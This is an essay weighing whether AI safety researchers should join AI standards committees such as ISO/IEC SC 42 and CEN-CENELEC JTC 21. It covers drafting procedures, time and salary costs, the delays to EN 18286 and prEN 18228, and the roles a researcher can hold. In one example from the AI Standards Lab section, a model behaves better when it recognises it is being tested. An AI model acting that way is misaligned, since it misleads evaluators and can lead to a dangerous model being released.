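# Is standards work the best use of AI safety researchers' time?

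## What standards work is and what it competes with

A formal standard is a document of rules or guidance for common use, agreed by consensus among members of a recognised standards body. Some fix the dimensions of a shipping container or the protocol behind Wi-Fi. Others set out how a company should manage the risk of failure in a road vehicle or in nuclear plant software. Standards bodies began writing them for artificial intelligence in the second half of the 2010s. The two committees that matter most here are SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and JTC 21, run jointly by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

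Some AI safety researchers, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, have joined such committees. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) urged researchers to take part while the work was still at an early stage. Committees expect technical reasons for any change to a text, so a single expert can have real influence, whereas a legislature hears experts only briefly. Committee members can also continue their research, which they would have to give up to work as specialists in a regulatory agency. Cihon found that few leading AI organisations were taking part, with only Google and Microsoft on the American committee that feeds into SC 42 and none on the British one. The report acknowledged that committee work takes some time beyond a researcher's ordinary work. It recommended joining committees where the topic matters for advanced AI and the other participants have little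 reason to attend to it, but this test does not account for what the researcher gives up.

On 8 August 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has held policy roles at OpenAI, published *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post favoured bringing safety expertise into existing standards bodies, but O'Keefe cautioned in footnote 14 that the opportunity cost of researchers' time should not be taken lightly.

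### Opportunity cost and marginal value

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a person's time or a sum of money. Marginal value is what one more person or dollar adds, given everyone already at work. Deciding whether a researcher should take a seat on a standards committee requires estimating both.

Suppose a researcher can spend the next three years either on a standards committee or on a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The team has ten people, and over three years it produces work worth 100 units, an average of 10 per person. If the team is short of computing power rather than people, an eleventh member might add only 4 units. The committee has nobody who knows the most capable models well, and her help would improve its standard by 6 units. In that case she should join the committee, because she would add 6 units there and give up only the 4 she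 would have added to the team, not the team's average of 10.

Now suppose that someone about as good would have taken the seat in her place. Her presence then improves the standard by perhaps 1, and she should join the testing team. The standard is as important as before, but less of its quality depends on her.

The numbers are invented, but the second case is realistic. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government AI safety institutes are particularly well placed for this work because they have technical staff, a mandate for international engagement and the standing to bring others together. If those institutes send people, an independent researcher's seat is worth less.

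### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Each member decides which of ISO's more than 250 active technical committees to join. Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members may comment but not vote. Most of the experts who write the drafts are practitioners in the relevant field.

A draft passes through six stages, as ISO describes them:

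1. Proposal. The committee's participating members vote on whether the world needs the standard, and supporters put forward experts to work on it.
2. Preparation. A working group of experts writes successive drafts until it agrees on one. Its members act as independent experts and not as delegates of their countries.
3. Committee. The national bodies on the parent committee comment on the draft and vote, and further drafts may follow. ISO (2020), in a guide for new delegates, marks this stage as optional.
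4. Enquiry. The draft goes to every ISO member body. Each gathers comments at home and casts a vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
5. Approval. Members vote yes or no on the final text, under the same thresholds. A text that fails goes back to the committee.
6. Publication.

The current rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), keeps this order, with a preliminary stage before it, and is the first to set a single common procedure for ISO and IEC. Other bodies' procedures differ in the details, but the AI Standards Hub finds that six broad stages fit all of them.

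Consensus here does not mean unanimity. Cihon notes that committees often reach it through small changes of wording. An individual expert can write text herself in the second stage. After that, she influences the standard mainly by persuading her national body to submit a comment or vote a certain way.

The European route has the same core but begins and ends with the European Commission. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the sequence. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal provisions in need of support and sets target dates. JTC 21, which has been at work since June 2021, then drafts the text with its working groups under national delegations. Drafters choose their verbs carefully, since "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex maps each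 requirement to the legal provision it serves, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping. The draft then goes to the national bodies for enquiry and a formal vote.

After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if satisfied. A European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in this way is called a harmonised standard. Commission officials also observe JTC 21's meetings, but they do not draft the standards.

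### Ways into a committee

To join an ISO working group, an expert has to be on ISO's register of participants. According to Danish Standards' *Communicating how to become a member of the ISO work*, experts can register either through the national standards body of the country where they live or through an organisation with liaison status. The national body is the simpler and quicker route.

National bodies run mirror committees, each of which follows the work of one ISO committee and, according to the International Plain Language Federation, appoints some of its own members to that committee. In the United States, the mirror for SC 42 belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, and Cihon reports that any US national materially affected by the standards may join. The British equivalent is a British Standards Institution committee called ART/1. JTC 21 also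 recruits through the national bodies. These arrangements do not formally exclude researchers, and ISO's *Get involved* lists academics and researchers among the people it is looking for.

Liaison status suits international associations. Cihon gives the example of the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies founded. A liaison organisation cannot vote on the final standard, but at committee level it can propose new standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts to working groups. A narrower category covers organisations that contribute to only one working group. A researcher whose employer belongs to such an association may find liaison status the more natural way to take part.

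The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also writes AI standards, and its working groups are much easier to join. For most of its AI ethics series, anyone interested only had to contact the working group. Cihon still thought SC 42 was the better place for long-term effort, because governments write ISO standards into regulation and a 2019 search found no such mandates for IEEE standards.

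People can also do most of the work on a standard outside the committee. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language and Adobe developed the PDF format before either became an ISO standard. An organisation with the right status can submit a finished specification to the parent committee of SC 42 for a vote among national bodies, and by 2019 this route had produced more than a hundred standards. A safety researcher could therefore help write a specification as part of her ordinary research and leave the committee stages to someone else, which would take less time away from her other work.

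### How a voluntary standard gains force

A formal standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. Companies adopt some standards anyway because they benefit from doing so. Phone manufacturers, for example, use a common protocol because a phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that cannot. Cihon calls these network standards and contrasts them with enforced standards, where compliance costs a company money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Pollution rules are the usual example. Most of what a safety researcher would want to put in a standard is closer to pollution rules than to phone protocols, so its value depends on what makes companies comply.

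The strongest pressure to follow a standard comes from law, because a regulation can cite the standard and make it compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* points out that relying on standards bodies lets governments regulate a complex technology without having the expertise in-house.

The EU uses a softer mechanism, the presumption of conformity. Anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and public authorities bear the burden of showing otherwise. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that this matters so much for AI because the Act's requirements are deliberately open. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". A company may work out for itself what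 those terms require, but it then has to defend its answer, whereas a standard can supply one in advance. As an example of how specific such a text can be, Pouget and Zuhdi cite technical rules that the Commission itself wrote for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic tests, which fix the number of experiments, who should administer the test, and the thresholds it must pass.

The presumption comes from the citation in the Official Journal, as Bisconti and Galisai stress, so even a good standard lacks it without a citation. The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. Years of work on the international text would therefore not have had direct legal effect in Europe, at least for that provision.

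Trade law has a similar but weaker effect. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The rule covers products and their related processes, not basic AI research, and few disputes under it have been resolved successfully.

Certification encourages companies to follow a standard by improving their reputation and access to markets. ISO tells its new delegates that it does not certify companies itself. Other organisations audit companies against the standard and issue the certificates. According to Cihon, ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although the whole process can cost more than $100,000 per facility. No general law required companies to adopt the standard, and they did so partly to earn the goodwill of environmental regulators.

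Contracts have a similar effect between buyer and seller. When a project manager at the US Department of Defense wants a supplier to follow a standard, the manager cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and later judges the supplier's performance against it. Large companies also require their suppliers to follow standards. A firm may also adopt a standard to protect itself in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums.

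### The four alternatives

Technical research is the search for methods that make AI systems reliable, safe when they fail, and open to inspection. Standards depend partly on this research. Bisconti and Galisai observe that standardisation requires stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that AI evaluation is not yet that mature. A researcher who moves from technical research to standards work may therefore slow the development of methods that standards need.

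Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or testing its safeguards. An evaluator learns about a particular existing model, while a standards committee member helps write a rule for many systems, most of which haven't been built yet. A test that works well in evaluations can later become part of a standard.

Legislative advocacy is work to get laws drafted, amended and passed, from meetings with lawmakers to electoral spending. A statute can bind a company directly, without certificates or purchasing contracts. But legislators often leave the detail to standards, as they did in the AI Act, so an advocate and a standards committee member may be working on different parts of the same obligation.

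The remaining alternative is work on safety frameworks, which are developers' own published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The terms can be confusing because *Safety standards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses its title phrase for a policy that a lab agrees to follow or that the law imposes on it. Its example is a requirement that a lab spend at least 5 per cent of a model's training cost on security audits before deploying a model able to replicate on its own. A developer can adopt a policy like that without any standards body.

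The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models falls between a company policy and a formal standard. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but it does not bring the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. However, the standards that JTC 21 is preparing focus on high-risk uses of AI, such as medical devices, while the Code is addressed to the companies that build general-purpose models. A researcher who worries mainly about the most capable of those models may care more about this difference in coverage than about the difference in legal force.

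## The time, money and skills that committee work takes

A committee seat mainly takes up the researcher's own time. The most useful figures come from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

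The last two figures are each one person's impression, and 80 hours a week sounds like an extreme case. Better figures are hard to find. A task group of JTC 21 surveyed the committee's participants in 2025 and asked about their time commitments, but the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) did not give the hours. There is more support for the general point that committee work takes a lot of time. Most of the experts who contributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation in European AI standards, including the time commitment.

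Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week. Over a three-year project it comes to 780 hours, or a little under two fifths of a full-time working year. If the interviewee's estimate of learning time is right, the researcher will need about 18 months to feel at ease, which is half of a three-year project and all of an 18-month one. Her first standard is therefore partly training, and if she leaves after it, she will have had little chance to use what she learned.

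Five hours a week may also achieve much less than a sixteenth of what 80 hours achieves. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees warned that the procedures are so complex that others can sideline anyone who is not heavily involved. Working groups settle wording in meetings, and someone who misses a meeting usually loses any point decided there. A researcher with little time would do better to follow one draft closely than to monitor a whole committee. In July 2026 JTC 21 had 35 documents in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

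Few people share the work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 participants in JTC 21 and put its figures to the European Commission (2025). More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent, or about 13 people, from civil society. If those 13 each worked five hours a week, they would supply 65 hours in total, fewer than one industry delegate working 80. The inputs to this calculation are unreliable, but it shows why one more person working full time could make a noticeable difference.

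### Fees, travel and salary

National standards bodies set their own membership fees. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reported that the Belgian fee was high enough for the leaders of environmental, social and consumer organisations to write jointly to the economy minister asking for its removal as a barrier, but it didn't give the amount. A researcher should first ask her own national body what it charges, because the fee may decide whether she joins through that body or through a liaison organisation.

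Travel adds to the time committee work takes. JTC 21 held its 11th plenary in Stavanger from 12 to 15 May 2025, with the option of attending remotely, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The 13th was in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, so the committee held three plenaries in roughly six months, and its working groups meet separately. With a day's travel each way, anyone who attends a four-day meeting in person spends six days on it.

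For a funder, though, salary will usually outweigh both. Suppose a senior researcher costs $160,000 a year to employ. An eighth of her time costs $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over a three-year project. Full-time committee work over the same period would cost $480,000. These sums leave out the value of the research she would otherwise have done, which for a strong researcher may be the larger loss.

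### How long one standard took

EN 18286 is a European quality management standard. It covers how AI providers should organise the design, testing, documentation and monitoring of their systems to comply with the AI Act. It was the first standard JTC 21 completed in support of the Act, so it is the best available guide to how long such work takes.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. The public enquiry on EN 18286, one of the requested standards, opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and ran for twelve weeks. The national bodies' final vote ran from 14 May to 11 June 2026, according to the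 project entry of the Serbian standards body, ISS, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted and published the standard in July. The Commission's citation of it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks regulation.

The standard took about 41 months from request to citation, and about 29 of those had passed before the public enquiry opened. By then the draft was about 55 pages long, and a researcher reading it for the first time would have been commenting on a structure that others had already settled. Anyone who wants to shape the main requirements has to take part during the long first phase, when there is little to show from month to month.

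CEN and CENELEC tried to shorten the later phases. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote and publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

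National bodies voted on EN 18286 anyway. The vote took only four weeks of the 41 months. Dealing with comments and preparing the final text took another sixteen weeks, so skipping both would have saved at most about five months, but comments made during the enquiry would have had to wait for the next edition. A researcher who plans to contribute only during the enquiry therefore has reason to find out whether the committee intends to hold a vote.

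CEN and CENELEC plan to make part of this permanent. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a reform due in early 2027. They would publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry if the committee had considered all the comments and agreed to make no technical changes. Working groups could also start drafting while members were voting on whether to take up the project. Both changes would make early participation more important.

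### The postponed duties and the remaining drafts

The late standards helped delay parts of the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act and gives delayed standards as one reason why complying had become more burdensome than expected. Another was that member states had been slow to set up their own authorities and assessment arrangements. Duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

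Someone who worked on EN 18286 from the start will wait more than four and a half years from the Commission's request to the first date on which companies must meet the high-risk duties that the standard supports. Companies may adopt it earlier, to prepare or to reassure customers, but a funder who wants results within two years should treat the wait as a drawback. The postponement does help researchers who have not yet joined, because most of the other standards are still open to change.

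The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is probably closest to safety researchers' concerns. ETUC reported that in December 2025 the working group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text and hoped to complete the draft that month. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would fill 67 hours of meetings. The draft then slipped by most of a year. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows that DIN issued a June 2026 edition and has since marked it as withdrawn. DIN opened the public enquiry on a new edition on 11 September and closed it on 11 November.

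EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties apply. That leaves little room for another delay of the kind the draft has already had.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was due to go to enquiry on 27 August 2025 but went on 7 May 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Between those dates, the European Commission reviewed the text and found that it needed improvement before it could support a presumption of conformity, so the drafters rewrote it. The standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and conformity assessment were all still in development in July 2026. In October, the European Parliament's researchers still counted EN 18286 as the only requested standard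 that had become a harmonised standard.

They also noted that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. A researcher who worries mainly about those models has no European harmonised standard for them to work on yet. She could join now to learn the procedures, which may take 18 months, but she would be betting that a request will come.

At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission representatives blamed the delays to the drafts largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Roberts and Ziosi heard instead that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because many could not attend consistently and newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. Both explanations could be true, since a committee can lack people able to write a sound technical requirement and still have too many members who attend irregularly. An expert who joins to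 help but attends only every third month could well make the delay worse.

### Writing a requirement that someone can check

The first skill is drafting, which differs from writing a research paper. Suppose a researcher proposes this sentence for a standard: "Providers should test their models thoroughly for dangerous abilities." With "should", a company could ignore the sentence and still claim to follow the standard. If she changes it to "shall", the company has to comply, and an auditor has to decide whether it did. But the auditor can't measure "thoroughly". The researcher might instead write that the provider shall record, for each hazard it identifies, the test used, the test conditions, the result it set in advance as acceptable, and the actual result. That version requires less than she wanted, but two auditors could agree on whether a company had met it.

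She also has to decide where the sentence belongs. Bisconti and Galisai explain that drafters classify each clause as either normative, which a company must follow, or informative, which is background. A good idea in an informative annex may educate readers, but companies don't have to act on it.

Standards are harder to draft for AI because the same model given the same input can produce different outputs. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard should define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation. A laboratory would first fix the random seeds and software versions and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in specified ways and report how much the result changed. Safety researchers have most to offer as drafters here, because a researcher who has run evaluations will know which variations matter, while someone with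 a background only in standards may not.

Negotiation takes up much of the remaining time. An expert who believes a rule is too weak has to show what it would miss and propose other wording, and she will often get part of what she asks for. She needs to know in advance which few clauses are worth weeks of argument, because other committee members will find her hard to work with if she fights every change from "shall" to "should", and the text will require very little if she accepts them all.

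Procedure is easier to learn than that kind of judgement, but not knowing it can waste a good contribution. In CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026), the organisers told drafters to use the correct template and to start each new stage from the version that central staff had edited, and warned that texts that depart from this may be rejected. Such training is becoming more common. CEN and CENELEC ran a session in December 2025 on the annex that maps a standard to the law, and AFNOR, the French standards body, has EU support to develop training for current and future members of JTC 21. These courses may reduce the learning time to below 18 months, though they cannot teach a newcomer which delegations care about which clauses.

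James Gealy's background, for example, suits the work. He leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models risks from AI. He previously spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview. His experience there included quality and risk management and writing technical procedures. None of this is machine learning research. Engineers from industries with long safety traditions already know how to write rules that an inspector can apply, and the field loses less alignment research when one of them joins a committee than when an alignment researcher does. But they need help from people who understand how advanced models fail.

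### Expert, editor or convenor

The least demanding way to take part is to comment on a draft from outside the committee. During a public enquiry, anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can do this through the national body without being a member of it. This might take a few days. Buying a copy of the draft adds a cost. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40 and the cybersecurity draft from €149.80 (the latter price is from DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

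A working group expert takes part earlier and more often, reading successive drafts, proposing replacement text and attending the meetings where the group decides which comments to accept. Some organisations that represent consumers, workers or small firms have a special status under EU law and can send experts too. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Technical Body Officers event* (2026), they have the same rights in a working group as all other experts and can also comment at the enquiry and the formal vote. One of these organisations, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This level of involvement suits a researcher who has strong views on a few clauses and can attend regularly, but does not want to be responsible for the whole document.

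The editor is responsible for the text. On the online drafting system that CEN and CENELEC use, editors have full access to the document, except that they cannot change it during a ballot. Editors have the advantage of usually proposing the wording that everyone else reacts to, but they also have to record group decisions they think are wrong and process comments on sections that do not interest them. Gealy co-edits the European risk management standard and, on SC 42, edits a standard on benchmarking and red teaming of language models (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). He also leads preliminary work there on a standard for the safety of AI models. Anyone doing all three would probably have no time for a full research programme.

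A convenor leads a working group, which involves planning the meetings, keeping the discussion moving and judging when the group has reached consensus. Convenors influence the agenda and the pace, but others expect them to be even-handed, so the role is poorly suited to pressing for particular safety requirements. It suits people who care more about finishing a sound standard than about any single clause. Convenors can also get outside support. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Christian Grafenauer, a convenor on EN 18286, among the fellows of StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in standards work.

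People tend to reach the more demanding roles by staying involved. When the technical boards called for a small group to finish the six late drafts, they asked for experts who were already active. The wider working groups would see the results for information and final comments. Someone who had put in two or three years by October 2025 could take part in preparing the near-final text, while a newcomer with better technical credentials could only comment afterwards.

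### The AI Standards Lab's method

Researchers can also let someone else translate their work into standards language. The AI Standards Lab set out to do this. It began in March 2023 as a pilot led by Koen Holtman at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on safety projects, and has since received grants.

The Lab's staff review the existing literature on AI safety to identify what might cause a risk, what harm could follow, and which measures would reduce it. They then use an internal style guide to rewrite this material in the language of standards and arrange it as risk checklists. The checklists go to JTC 21 as proposed text, so the researchers whose papers are used don't need to attend any meetings. For example, a paper might show that a model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The cause of risk would be the model's ability to recognise a test.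 The harm would be that a company releases a dangerous model because of a misleading result, and a measure might be to include tests that closely resemble ordinary use.

The Lab also planned to convert sections of a risk management profile for general-purpose AI that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley had published. This saves effort because the profile already groups the research by the decisions a developer has to make.

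In an advertisement with a January 2024 deadline, the Lab offered two or three full-time analysts $25 to $35 an hour for 8 to 12 months. At that rate, a full working year of 2,080 hours would cost $52,000 to $73,000 in pay, before overheads. In the earlier example, an eighth of a senior researcher's time over three years would cost $60,000, so a similar sum would buy more than two and a half times as many hours from an analyst. The Lab asked for strong technical writing and experience in a field such as machine learning, high-risk software or safety engineering, but not for research publications.

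Text that takes little work to write is useful only if the committee uses it. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the group writing the risk management standard had set some contributions aside to finish sooner, and would return to them in 2026 in a separate project, a catalogue of risks. The July 2026 list from Luxembourg includes a draft technical report with the words "Check List for AI Risks Management" in its title. ETUC did not say who had written the contributions, so it is unclear whether they included the Lab's. But checklists are easy to set aside, because they are long and a committee in a hurry can remove them without disrupting the rest of the document. In the European system a technical report gives information and contains no requirements, so material that ends up in one loses most of its force.

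### Ways to spare scarce researchers

Cihon has suggested that leading AI companies copy large firms in other industries, which employ dedicated staff, sometimes whole teams, to follow the standards bodies and bring in expertise when they need it. A staff member might invite a researcher to one meeting, or circulate a draft inside the company and collect comments. The researcher would spend a day or two, and the staff member would handle the rest. Individuals could do the same for the wider safety community, and Cihon gave the example of Tony Barrett's work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

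Having one permanent representative saves time mostly because fewer people have to learn how committees work. If ten researchers each joined a committee for one project, they would spend a combined fifteen years learning this part-time. A permanent representative would learn it once, and would still be there when the same argument came up again eighteen months later. A non-profit with someone in Gealy's position already works roughly this way. SaferAI attended the Copenhagen plenary as part of national delegations, so it did not need a special status.

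The arrangement is weakest in the meeting itself. If another delegate offers a compromise on a technical clause, the representative has to know on the spot whether the new wording still achieves the clause's purpose. Checking with researchers first will sometimes take too long, and JTC 21's calendar now puts strict time limits on resolving comments. The representative therefore needs to understand the research well, and at least a few researchers have to answer messages within a day or so. A funder paying for such a post might reasonably ask which researchers have agreed to do that.

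NIST's "zero drafts" also save time, and they let researchers contribute before there is a committee to join. NIST prepares these preliminary texts with outside comments, then offers them to a standards body as a starting point. Roberts and Ziosi describe pilots by NIST and the AI Standards Hub that invite a broader range of people to comment on drafts and pass the results on to the committees. But some of the civil society representatives they interviewed thought that only full participation would bring meaningful influence.

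Commenting on an early draft gives a researcher no control over what follows, and a committee can spend two years rewriting the text. Even so, a few days spent on the draft's definitions and test methods could be a good use of her scarce time compared with what else she could do that week. They would be better spent if a permanent representative were there to defend those passages later. Either way, she could keep her main job, which removes much of the opportunity cost that O'Keefe warned about.

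### What it does to a research career

Standards do not list individual authors. The foreword to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears in the sample text in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), credits only the technical committee and its Danish secretariat, so a researcher could not use the document to show which sections she wrote. She also cannot easily write about the work while it is going on, because JTC 21's projects are subject to confidentiality requirements until the drafts become public. Hiring panels in the field read publication lists, where three years of standards work can look like a gap.

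A researcher can avoid some of the loss by publishing the research behind a proposal before submitting it, and Cihon has encouraged participants to be open about what they contribute. She can also publish what she learns from committee work. Marion Ho-Dac and Cécile Pellegrini, French academics who serve as experts for AFNOR and JTC 21, worked with a colleague to edit a free guide to complying with the AI Act. Committee roles also count for something outside academia, because an organisation that hires people for standards or compliance work will know what a standards editor does, even if a machine learning department does not.

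Committee work does the most damage early in a career. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers need papers to get their next post, and they may have to move to another country, which can mean starting again with another national body. Established researchers are harmed less by publishing fewer papers, but their research time is probably worth more to the field. The trade-off is often best for people in neither group, such as safety engineers, technical writers, former auditors, and researchers who have already decided to move into policy.

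A researcher is likely to suit committee work if she has written procedures that other people had to follow, can patiently debate a single verb, and has an employer who will commit to several years of it. It also helps if she knows the subject of a particular draft unusually well. In December 2025 the group working on the dataset standard was still asking for contributions, which is a better reason to join than a general feeling that standards matter.

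Irregular attendance is probably the strongest reason not to join a committee, given what Roberts and Ziosi heard about newcomers reopening settled questions. A researcher also has reason to hesitate if she expects to change jobs within a year, or if her best ideas still change every few months and she would not want a rule to fix them in place. She could still advise a permanent representative. If she is unsure, she could comment on one draft during its public enquiry and write replacement text for every clause she objects to. That takes a week or two and would help her judge whether she could bear three years of such work.

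## What a seat on a standards committee can change

Suppose a researcher persuades a working group to write that a provider shall test its safeguards against attackers with plenty of time and money. Four things have to happen before that requirement makes a catastrophe less likely. It has to remain in the standard through the rest of the drafting and the votes. The standard has to come into force while the kind of model she had in mind is still in use. It has to apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. And it has to lead those developers to do something they would not have done anyway.

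All four conditions must hold for a standard to reduce catastrophic risk. If every frontier developer already runs the test, for example, a clause requiring it does nothing about that risk, even if the clause is well worded, arrives on time and covers all of them. The conditions don't account for ordinary harms such as biased hiring software, which a standard might reduce even if it had no effect on frontier risk.

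### Holding a role and changing a text

SaferAI is a good test case for the first link because of James Gealy's committee roles. He co-leads the project for the European risk management standard, prEN 18228, and edits SC 42's standard on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. ETUC reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, so a small non-profit has done well to help lead one of the committee's central drafts.

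These positions show that SaferAI has access, but the public drafts only partly show whether it has changed a text. Work on prEN 18228 began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN, and the draft released for comment is dated May 2026. A provider that follows it must identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety researcher would welcome some of the details. For instance, the definition of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse, so a company can't dismiss every deliberate abuse of its system as someone else's responsibility.

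The draft is weaker on how much risk is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC's enquiry text requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could estimate the same chance of disaster, reach opposite decisions about release, and both comply. The examples of hazards appear only in an informative annex.

SaferAI may not have lost an argument here. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content because they have long experience with the products. They doubt that the experts on JTC 21 could produce similar numbers for a field as varied and new as AI.

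An outsider also can't tell which sentences are in the draft because of Gealy. The draft follows established principles of product safety, and an engineer from the medical device industry might have written much the same text. An earlier decision probably matters more than any later choice of verb. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of what ETUC called the specificities of the European context. The existing international standard on AI risk applies ISO 31000, a general standard about risks to an organisation's own objectives. The European draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. ETUC did not report who had argued for developing the standard separately.

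Such evidence is hard to get for any committee. Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews partly because many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a standard. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, officials answered that they held no documents showing them, as the European Commission recounted in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness on 27 November 2026, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). For now a funder has to rely largely on the grantee's own account. It could ask the grantee to keep a dated list of her proposals and, when a draft becomes public, to mark the ones it includes.

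There is even less to judge in TS 42119-8, which ISO still lists as a newly registered project, although a working group has prepared a draft. It covers the quality of "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, treating safety as one part of quality and red teaming as one method. That fits a chatbot better than an AI agent that operates other software. Gealy edits the text, but MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) names Singapore as the proposer. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April 2026 plenary that considered it, and any of those bodies can object to an editor's wording.

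### How a clause gets lost

National bodies often ask for opposite changes during the public enquiry. The working group can look for a compromise or reject some of the comments. Pouget and colleagues explain that it can also drop the disputed material, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested. Clauses that would cost companies money seem the most likely to be dropped.

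Companies are also well placed to start such disputes. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, so a company with people on six committees can influence six votes, while a safety non-profit may have someone on only one or two.

In Europe a clause must also pass the Commission's legal review. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content, but in February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts that JTC 21 was preparing for the AI Act. A requirement that goes well beyond the Act will probably be hard to defend in that review, even if it is sensible.

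The shortcut that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025 changes these odds. When comments on the enquiry draft are held for the next edition, opponents cannot remove a clause already in the draft. This helps safety specialists who worked on the draft but hurts those who planned to strengthen it through comments.

### Whether the standard arrives in time

JTC 21's delays have already made it miss its legal deadlines, but for frontier risk it matters more how those delays compare with the pace of model development. If the schedule for TS 42119-8 started at the April 2026 plenary, ISO's timelines of 18 to 36 months would put publication between October 2027 and April 2029. Mistakes can last for years after publication. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that ISO reviews its standards every five years and that IEC's review periods range from three to twelve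 years.

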